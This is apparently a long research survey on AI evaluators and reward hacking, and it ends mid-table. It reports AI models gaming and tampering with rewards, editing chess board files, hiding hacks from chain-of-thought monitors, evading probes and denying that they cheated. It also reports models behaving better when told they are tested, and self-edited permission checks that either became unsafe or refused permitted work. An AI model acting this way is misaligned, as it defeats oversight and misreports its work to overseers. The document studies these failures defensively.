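Experts in weapons chemistry largely agree on what is dangerous, but there is no such standard for other judgments, such as which safety research is worth doing. Developers may want AI systems to make those judgments if AI development outpaces human researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this by asking them which of two research proposals is better and comparing their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers.

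Even the researchers often disagreed. Four of them scored each set of proposals, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. Before the discussions, they agreed an estimated 53% of the time. The estimate rose to 68% when only revised scores that they felt strongly about were counted. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%.

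The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this could be luck. Other leading models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one addressed it. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people.

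Nobody optimized the proposals in these tests to score well with the models, so 60% is the accuracy before any optimization. The benchmark also leaves out the pairs on which researchers disagreed most. If developers used such a model to reward an AI system for writing good proposals, the system would have a weak signal to learn from and many errors to exploit.

### Rewarding what the monitor misses

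Training can make a monitor less accurate without changing the monitor at all. Suppose developers penalize the warehouse robot whenever a monitor catches it taking a shortcut through the packing area. The shortcut gains g points, the monitor catches it with probability p, and the penalty is F. On average, breaking the rule pays when

g > p × F

With g = 10 and F = 50, it pays if the chance of detection is below 20%. That chance varies from one shortcut to another, however. The monitor might catch 90% of shortcuts across the open floor but only 5% of those behind tall pallets:

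| Shortcut | Gain | Expected penalty | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the open floor | 10 | 0.90 × 50 = 45 | −35 |
| Behind the pallets | 10 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | +7.5 |

If 95 of every 100 shortcuts cross the open floor before training, the monitor catches about 86 of the 100. Training makes shortcuts across the open floor rarer and those behind the pallets more common, until nearly all the remaining shortcuts are behind the pallets and the monitor catches 5% of them. This can happen even if the robot has no information about the monitor, because training reinforces whatever earned more reward.

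A larger penalty helps, but false alarms limit how much. If the monitor flags harmless trips at a rate f, those trips incur the penalty too, and breaking the rule pays when

g > (p − f) × F

With f = 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 10/(0.05 − 0.01) = 250 points to discourage shortcuts behind the pallets. If a shortcut looked no more suspicious than an ordinary trip, p would equal f and no penalty would be large enough.

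A weak penalty from a monitor may not discourage cheating, but if the penalty dominates the reward, the model can mainly learn to evade the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares the average size of the monitor's penalty with the rest of the reward early in training, before the model has learned to cheat. The experiments give the penalty half, equal or double the weight of the reward for a correct answer. They also vary how the monitor intervenes, from a penalty proportional to its suspicion score to leaving flagged attempts out of training.

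A well-chosen penalty can still work with an imperfect monitor. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes experiments that compared several remedies for cheating. These included penalties for detected cheating and "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions openly permit the unwanted behavior so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. With the best remedies, models performed about as well as models trained where cheating was impossible, and cheating did not increase significantly. Results varied between training runs.

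Some models explicitly weigh the risk of detection. OpenAI has published the reasoning of a model that was told not to use code. The model considered that there was no penalty and that perhaps nobody would know, then realized that its use of code would be visible and decided to comply. The same reasoning would have favored breaking the rule if the model had thought it could do so unseen.

Penalties that come after training may have no effect. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a simulated society of AI agents punished members that committed crimes. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. The sanctions did not change its instructions, and unlike a penalty during training, they did not change the model.

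### Google's misapplied penalty

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, so a monitor can read that reasoning as well as the answer. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to read a more advanced model's reasoning during training. With only a simple prompt, GPT-4o was very effective at detecting reward hacking, because the advanced model often stated how it planned to subvert the task.

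A mistake at Google showed how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable for detecting hacks. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

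A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

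Such accidents have also happened in production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

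Penalizing only a model's final output may still make its reasoning less revealing. *Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* describes models that could see the code for checking their answers, which included the correct answer. Early in training, their reasoning openly mentioned this. After training that penalized only the final output, they worked on the problem without mentioning the code. The note suggests two explanations. The first is that the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so changing one can change the other. The second is that the answer follows from the reasoning, so training can improve the answer's score by changing the reasoning.

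### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of learned evaluator. Their "Scientist AI" would learn to explain the world, not to please people or achieve goals. One part would generate theories that account for the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate passed a threshold set by people.

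Suppose the warehouse robot's camera shows a coat behind a pallet. One theory, with a probability of 70%, is that somebody hung it there, and driving past would be harmless. The other, with a probability of 30%, is that a person is wearing it, in which case driving past has a 20% chance of injuring them. The estimated probability of harm is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. An evaluator that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk as zero.

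Bengio and colleagues expect this design to be more trustworthy for three reasons. Nothing that happens in the world would change the predictor's training objective, so it would gain no reward by influencing events. They would also have it make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. And its training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to the right probabilities. Heavier optimization against a fixed reward model, by contrast, eventually makes the results worse.

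Defining harm is one difficulty, as it is with formal specifications. The predictor could instead estimate whether people would call the outcome harmful, but it would then also learn the errors and disagreements in the human judgments it was trained on.

Rare harms make the threshold hard to choose. With a threshold of 0.1%, an agent that took a million actions, each with a risk just below the threshold, would be expected to cause nearly 1,000 harmful outcomes. A lower threshold would block more harmless actions. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a calibrated predictor with no specific evidence about an action would estimate its risk at 0.01%. A threshold of 0.001% would therefore block every action that the predictor lacked enough evidence to clear.

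The agent behind the guardrail would still have goals. If its developers counted a blocked action as a failure during training, the agent would learn to propose actions whose risk the predictor underestimated, just as Gao and colleagues' language models learned to write answers that the reward model overrated. A predictor without goals has no motive to help the agent, but it can still be wrong. Its uncertainty estimates should help, because it should be less confident that an unfamiliar plan is safe. In practice, though, a neural network with limited training would have to approximate those estimates, and the approximations could be wrong for the same unfamiliar plans. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this problem and include defenses against attacks and unfamiliar situations in their research plan.

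The 2025 paper presents its argument without equations and has no curve like Gao and colleagues'. Researchers could measure such a curve by training an agent to get the predictor to approve its actions, then comparing the predicted risk of the approved actions with the harm they caused in a simulation.

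## Can a learned evaluator stay fixed while the rest of the system learns?

Gao and colleagues kept each reward model fixed while a language model optimized against it. In a system that keeps learning, an evaluator can lose accuracy even without being exploited, because training changes the network that supplies its input. Designers can arrange the evaluator in three ways, and its verdicts can change under all of them.

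The evaluator can share weights with the rest of the model, as when a chatbot decides for itself whether to refuse a request. Any training that changes those weights can then change the evaluator's judgments, even training on a task unrelated to safety.

Designers can instead freeze a separate evaluator, but the internal representations it reads can change as the model learns, as Byrnes pointed out about LeCun's agent.

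The last option is to retrain the evaluator after each update to the model. This keeps it current but exposes it to feedback tampering.

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of drift behind these problems. In motivation drift, an agent's preferences change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the preferences stay the same but the agent interprets the world differently. For example, someone who protects pets might decide that cows are pets too.

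Hard-wiring the goals prevents motivation drift, but Herd and colleagues argue that it makes representation drift worse, because the agent can't use its intelligence to reinterpret a goal whose original terms no longer fit. People are more flexible. A Christian who loses their faith often keeps helping the poor, and Herd and colleagues suggest this is because helping has become rewarding in itself. An agent that could come to value new things in this way would cope better with new ideas, but its motivations could drift, and it might have more reason to tamper with them. Herd and colleagues leave the choice between the two designs open.

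### One detector before and after an update

Suppose the warehouse robot's vision network describes each aisle with two numbers, x and y. At first, x is 1 if a person is there and 0 if not, while y is 1 in dim light and −1 in bright light. A frozen detector reads only the first number and raises an alarm if it is at least 0.5. Engineers then train the network on new images, and afterwards it mixes the two numbers:

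x′ = 0.6x − 0.8y

y′ = 0.8x + 0.6y

| Aisle | Numbers before | Alarm before | Numbers after | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, dim | (1, 1) | Yes | (−0.2, 1.4) | No |
| Person, bright | (1, −1) | Yes | (1.4, 0.2) | Yes |
| Empty, dim | (0, 1) | No | (−0.8, 0.6) | No |
| Empty, bright | (0, −1) | No | (0.8, −0.6) | Yes |

The person detector has become a light detector, although its weights and threshold are the same as before.

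The network still contains the information the detector needs, since 0.6x′ + 0.8y′ equals 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise. Engineers can find this correction without labeling any images. They run the same images through the old and new networks, then fit a map from the new numbers to the old ones.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often real detectors fail in this way. Duan trained linear probes on two small language models to detect four things, including harmful requests and personal information. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again, making 2,520 comparisons in total. The measure was the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing would give 50%.

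Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. The measure fell by at least five percentage points in only 1.9% of comparisons. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven dropped below 70%, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those related to refusals were the most stable.

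New probes trained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. In a separate test, 111 of 216 cases needed repair, and mapping the new activations back to the old ones repaired them all without new labels. A case counted as repaired if it regained at least half the loss or if the measure rose above 70%.

If a model keeps training, its detectors need this repair repeatedly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a similar map restored it in all nine cases tested.

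However, drift is not inevitable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can still work on a model trained to imitate a stronger one's reasoning, even though its representations rotated. Designers can also make a detector less sensitive to rotation by having it compare each input with a set of reference examples. If they run the references through the updated network too, a pure rotation leaves the distances between the input and the references unchanged. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested such detectors after refusal training. On one model, they lost less than five points on average in every setting.

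### The right order with the wrong threshold

A detector can keep ranking examples correctly and still fail. Suppose an update only adds 0.6 to every score in the original warehouse example. People now score 1.6 and empty aisles 0.6, so the ranking is still perfect, but every aisle sets off the alarm.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this problem in 16 updates to public language models. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept that threshold fixed. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the ranking measure never moved by more than about half a percentage point. In the earlier example of a million actions, that increase would raise the number of false alarms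 from about 10,000 to about 151,000.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target, but this does not show whether the detector still catches harmful prompts. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the frozen probe to miss one category of harm. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five attempts. The ranking and false-alarm checks both missed it, but a test on labeled harmful prompts from each category detected it. Engineers who freeze a detector therefore also need to keep a labeled test set and test the detector on it after every update.

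### When the categories themselves are replaced

Realignment works only if the new representation still has something that corresponds to the old concept. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents that replace their whole ontology, the set of things and states they use to describe the world. Suppose an agent that understands classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. The goal is then undefined, and the agent has to translate it into its new ontology before it can plan.

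Defining the goal by what the agent senses would avoid the crisis, because its sensors stay the same. But de Blanc objects that the agent may then try to manipulate its sensor input, as it would with a delusion box.

de Blanc's alternative is to match each state in the new model with states in the old one. A good match lets either model simulate the other. The agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, and the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. A computer searches for the translation that makes the differences as small as possible. The value of a new state s is then

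U_new(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_old(t)

where P(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state t.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places. It then discovers that there are five. The best translation matches the new ends with the old ends, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third, and it splits the middle place about equally between the old second and third. The new right-hand end gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

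The result is less satisfactory for a prohibition. If the old third place had carried a penalty of 1,000, the new fourth place would also carry 1,000, but the middle place only about 500. An agent with enough to gain might then enter a place its designers would have prohibited. Designers could apply the full penalty to any state with a substantial chance of matching a prohibited one, but this would also rule out some harmless states.

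de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computing power for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search found several different translations, and the result above was the best of ten runs. No such search could yet translate "nobody is harmed" between two large neural networks.

### Retraining the evaluator

A frozen detector also fails if developers use it to train the model it reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. The only safety signal was a penalty on activations that a detector classified as harmful. When the detector stayed fixed, training moved the model's activations to the harmless side of the detector's boundary, but the model kept giving harmful answers. Harmful answers became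 much less common when the researchers refitted the detector after every training step.

The retrained model rarely refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it wrote that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A new detector trained after the experiment could still detect harmfulness from the activations about as well as before, so retraining the model had not hidden the concept.

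Each refit in this experiment changed the detector's weights but used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless labeled answers, processed by the latest version of the model. A developer could therefore protect the examples with a cryptographic signature and refit the weights as the model changes. This would keep the detector up to date with the model's representations, but people would have to add examples to cover new kinds of harm. Allowing additions is risky, since Shire and Kim found that even a small share of corrupted examples can make a recalibrated detector miss most violations.

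Another approach is to train the model to keep its representations readable. Dingeto added small predictors to a language model during training and penalized the model when the predictors could not recover chosen information from its activations. In a model with 160 million parameters, independent probes recovered the information with a score of at least 95% in most configurations, compared with 77% to 80% without the extra training. Developers have to choose in advance what must stay readable, and larger models may behave differently.

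### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a severe test of whether a safeguard can survive further learning. The developer can't control later training, and a user may fine-tune the model to remove the safeguard. Ordinary refusal training often fails after a few fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights on one batch of examples.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this by simulating an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful material during training. The method then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. Maximizing the attacker's error didn't work well, because the error rose sharply for a few steps and then fell again. Making the model's predictions as uncertain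 as possible held the attacker back for longer. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps in tests with up to 26 kinds of attack.

Later tests were less favorable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites two studies in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers in this field often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last only several hundred. The benchmark tests 21 models against nine kinds of attack to make such claims easier to compare.

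O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They searched the training data for terms associated with biological threats, and in one version used a classifier to check some of the documents that contained them. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The 6.9-billion-parameter models they then trained from scratch resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant biology text. That was more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

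The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the processing of harmful topics helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and dangerous information in the prompt at the same time. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that rescaling some of the same models' weights, without changing their output, could erase or even reverse the advantage of filtering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defenses, but advises developers to combine it with others. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that larger protein models took more resources to retrain on the missing material.

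These methods protect a model's refusals or its ignorance, which is related to protecting an evaluator but not the same. A refusal reflects a judgment about a request, so rehearsing attacks might help preserve such judgments. Ignorance could be a disadvantage, since an evaluator that has never learned about dangerous biology will probably be worse at recognizing it.

### Safety checks in agents that rewrite themselves

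An agent can also change by editing its own code. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that check permission before an agent takes a protected action. Language models repeatedly rewrote these programs, often to make them more efficient. Every program was correct at first, and a separate record of the agent's actions showed whether later versions were safe.

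One efficient rewrite of a program stores the result of a permission check and repeats the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes. It passes all the original tests. The service then introduces delegated permission, which someone else can revoke without changing the token. The rewritten program keeps acting after the permission is revoked, while the original remains correct because it checks every time.

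Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four rounds of editing. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All the original programs still worked.

Many self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier programs with their scores and choose the best. To test how this affects recovery, the researchers ran 48 editing histories using parts of two existing systems. In one condition the archive kept its old scores after the change, and in the other it rescored the programs with updated tests. After 60 edits, the selected programs performed as follows:

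| Result | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the updated tests | 22 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Fully correct on the updated tests | 7 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

"Fully correct" means that a program also completes all permitted work. In each of the 22 unsafe cases, the archive already contained a correct program, but the old scores favored the unsafe one. These failures occurred because the system relied on results from outdated tests, a simpler cause than the limit established by the theorem on update gates, which is that no gate can judge every possible update correctly. The three failures that remained on independent tests show that current scores help only as far as the tests cover the relevant situations.

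Which program the system checks also matters. In a related experiment, retesting only the program that the editor would revise next left all 22 unsafe programs running, while retesting the program about to run removed them.

Detecting a failure did not always stop it either. Some systems keep the current program if they reject every proposed replacement, even when the current program has failed the same tests. In 14 such cases, this rule always left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program always restored safety. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the current code, compared with one when the editor started from the original.

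In the main study, systems could stay safe without giving up their improvements. Those that ran the full tests on every version, or went back to an earlier version that had passed them, ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. But the tasks were controlled, with exact rules about permission, and the tests were reliable. With a learned evaluator of vaguer harms, it would be less certain which earlier version was safe to restore.

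The editors could not change the tests. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that if a system can also revise how it proposes and approves updates, earlier checks may no longer be valid. Developers would then have to reassess the checking procedure as well as each new program.

### Held-out evaluators

One precaution is to keep a separate evaluator outside the improvement process. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) define such an evaluator as a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the process "cannot read, train on, or modify". They used one to test a simulated robot arm controlled by a language model. The model's weights were fixed, but a second process could rewrite the rules and facts in the model's instructions. This second process kept a rewrite if the robot passed at least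 three more practice tests and was no less safe.

On 99 held-out trials, the improved instructions passed 18 to 42 more than the original ones. But the arm also hit the table seven times in these trials, a danger that the practice tests had not screened out. Every collision happened with improved instructions and involved the same part of a finger. That part sits 12 millimeters below the fingertip position that the robot's tools report, so the agent could not detect the problem. Yang and Xu conclude that the software controlling the arm's movement should enforce clearance from the table, where the improvement process can't change it.

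When the system also rewrote its own method of improvement, the new instructions scored higher on average, but three runs of each method were too few to show a reliable advantage. The new instructions also led to two table contacts, compared with none for the original method, so they failed a safety requirement Yang and Xu had set in advance.

This evaluator could not drift with the agent, because it read the exact position of every object from the simulator. A warehouse has no such record, so a held-out evaluator there would need its own cameras and a detector trained separately from the robot's network. New uniforms or other changes in the warehouse could still make the evaluator inaccurate, and authorized people would have to update it. They would also have to limit how often they used its scores to choose between versions of the robot, since repeated selection would favor versions that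 the evaluator mistakenly scored too high, even if the robot never saw the tests.

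## Do AI systems tamper with their evaluators, and does locking them help?

Locking an evaluator so that an agent can't change it takes work, which is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise tamper with it. Experiments with language models now provide evidence on whether agents do, but many use "reward hacking" to cover both tampering and gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the evaluator without changing it. A lock should prevent only tampering.

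### The first demonstration

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the first known language model that learned to tamper with its reward after training only on milder kinds of cheating. Researchers trained it in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. They then gave it access to a version of its own code in an environment it had never been trained in, and tested whether it would change the part that set its reward.

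The model tampered with its evaluator by editing its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137, so chance does not explain the difference.

The researchers then tried to remove the behavior by training the model not to flatter users. This made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it, and adding Anthropic's usual harmlessness training made no significant difference.

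The conditions favored tampering. The researchers rewarded dishonesty on purpose, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad where it could plan without oversight. Anthropic made no claim about how often the models of the time would tamper in realistic situations.

### Models that grade themselves

A model that grades its own work does not need to edit any code to raise its score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when that grade becomes the reward. The experiments used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and trained them under three conditions:

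| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The "honest" condition is needed because models tend to overrate their work even when they gain nothing from it. Grade inflation is the average grade a model gives itself minus its average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models summarized news articles, inflation was about 0.92 if the grade set the reward and 0.55 if it did not. When they classified movie reviews as positive or negative, inflation was about 0.20 if the grade set the reward and close to zero if it did not.

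Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the score was external. Mistral inflated its grades while getting 75% of arithmetic problems right, so a model can perform well and still inflate its grades.

Part of the 0.55 comes from how accuracy is measured rather than from overconfidence. Summaries are scored by how closely their wording matches a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can score low. The 0.37 gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

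The paper also proves that inflation is the best strategy in this situation. Suppose honest work earns at most r per step, a perfect self-awarded grade earns 1, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. A model that always awards itself 1 earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If the model works honestly for one step and then awards itself 1 forever, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r less than it would earn by awarding itself 1 from the start. With r = 0.2, one honest step lowers its total discounted reward by at least 0.8, however much it values later rewards.

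This is closest to evaluator tampering because the model controls the recorded score, but the developers gave it that control. The equivalent of locking the evaluator is to stop using the grade as the reward, which removed the extra inflation but left the ordinary overconfidence.

### An open and a locked scoring script

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents tamper with a scoring script and the overhead of preventing it. The agents had to improve machine-learning programs that predict credit risk, classify images or judge whether a sentence is positive. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the training script, the test data and the scoring script. The agents therefore had access to the script that scored them, much as agents in REALab could push the blocks that recorded their reward.

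The benchmark counts two kinds of cheating separately. Evaluator tampering is editing the scoring script, and "leakage" is using the test data or its answers during training. Leakage is closer to gaming because the evaluator stays intact but the score no longer measures what it should.

Locking the scoring script means that the system calculates the official score with a clean copy stored outside the folder. The agent can still edit its own copy, but this has no effect on the result. A second lock denies access to the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen tried each lock alone and both together, first against scripted attacks and then with agents that they had simply asked to improve the score:

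| Arrangement | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary agents tamper successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring script locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Locking the scoring script was enough against the ordinary agents because they never tried to use the test data during training. The scripted attacks show that it would not have been enough against an agent that tried both to tamper with the script and to use the test data.

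With ordinary agents, locking the script increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. For a control agent that changed nothing, both locks together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' repeated edits and evaluations, each of which required more trusted checks. Locking only the test data added a few percent.

The 50% figure calls for caution. The benchmark counts any change to the scoring script as an attempt, so some edits may have been mistakes rather than deliberate tampering, although the reported scores tended to exceed the true ones. The runs were also split evenly between two agent designs. If one design always edited the script and the other never did, the average would be 50% but would show little about agents in general. Both language models were small and far behind current systems.

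The lock's effect depends less on the model, because no model can change the score by editing a copy of the script that isn't used for scoring. But Atinafu and Cohen did not test agents that try to break out of the folder through the operating system. Their file-access log can also miss files opened by programs the agent starts.

### Cheating by frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable AI models, cheat too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the setup of a task. This was gaming and probably included some tampering. The models understood what users wanted, and they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

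Asking a model about its own conduct may be less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

A chess experiment by Palisade Research gives a clearer example of tampering. The researchers told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs by the study's latest count, and that the older o1-preview tried to in 36%. One method was to edit the file that stored the board, which is input tampering because the rules of chess stayed the same but applied to a false position. Locking the board file would have stopped this method, but locking only the rules would not have.

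Cheating rates vary too much between tests to summarize in a single figure. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which includes chances for both gaming and tampering, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 frontier models. The models in Palisade's test, by contrast, could not win without cheating.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied gaming on difficult programming tasks. The tasks came from three large open-source projects, whose developers had already fixed each problem in a later version. Gui removed the later versions from the computer and cut off the internet so the models could not find the answers by searching. Nine models each attempted 20 tasks three times.

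Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action Gui considers ordinary engineering. The models usually made an honest attempt first and began searching when they got stuck, starting with the project's records and then moving to the rest of the computer. Gui did not count ordinary browsing of the project's history or remembering the fix from training as searching. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. Gui did not test any GPT models.

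Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was available. This would explain why models keep searching when the answer is unavailable, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without available answers.

### When cheating affects other behavior

Besides producing false scores, learning to tamper can make a model behave worse in other situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models behave worse in unfamiliar situations. In one such experiment, published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. The cheats interfered with how the tests reported their results, so this was mainly tampering.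 Once the model had learned to cheat, its misalignment increased on all six evaluations that Anthropic used.

The model did not discover the cheats on its own, so the experiment does not show how often production training would lead to them. But it gives developers a reason to lock evaluators during training as well as in use, because training is unlikely to reinforce a cheat that never earns a reward. Inoculation prompting, which openly permits the cheating, can also limit the wider effects, but Højmark and colleagues describe it as only a partial remedy.

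### Lower rates in newer models

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than others on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models on 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated. The results below for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models are from Gray Swan's front page, and the others are from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

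| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models, support the claim of improvement. The ranking at the top is less certain. For Opus 5.5, plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

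The score combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. No lock on an evaluator would have prevented that, so the table does not show how much each model would benefit from such a lock.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. According to Faisal, it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

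### Telling a model that its behavior is being measured

A low rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary use if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. In November 2026, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one sentence to the start of the prompt for a honeypot, a task containing a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior.

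| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
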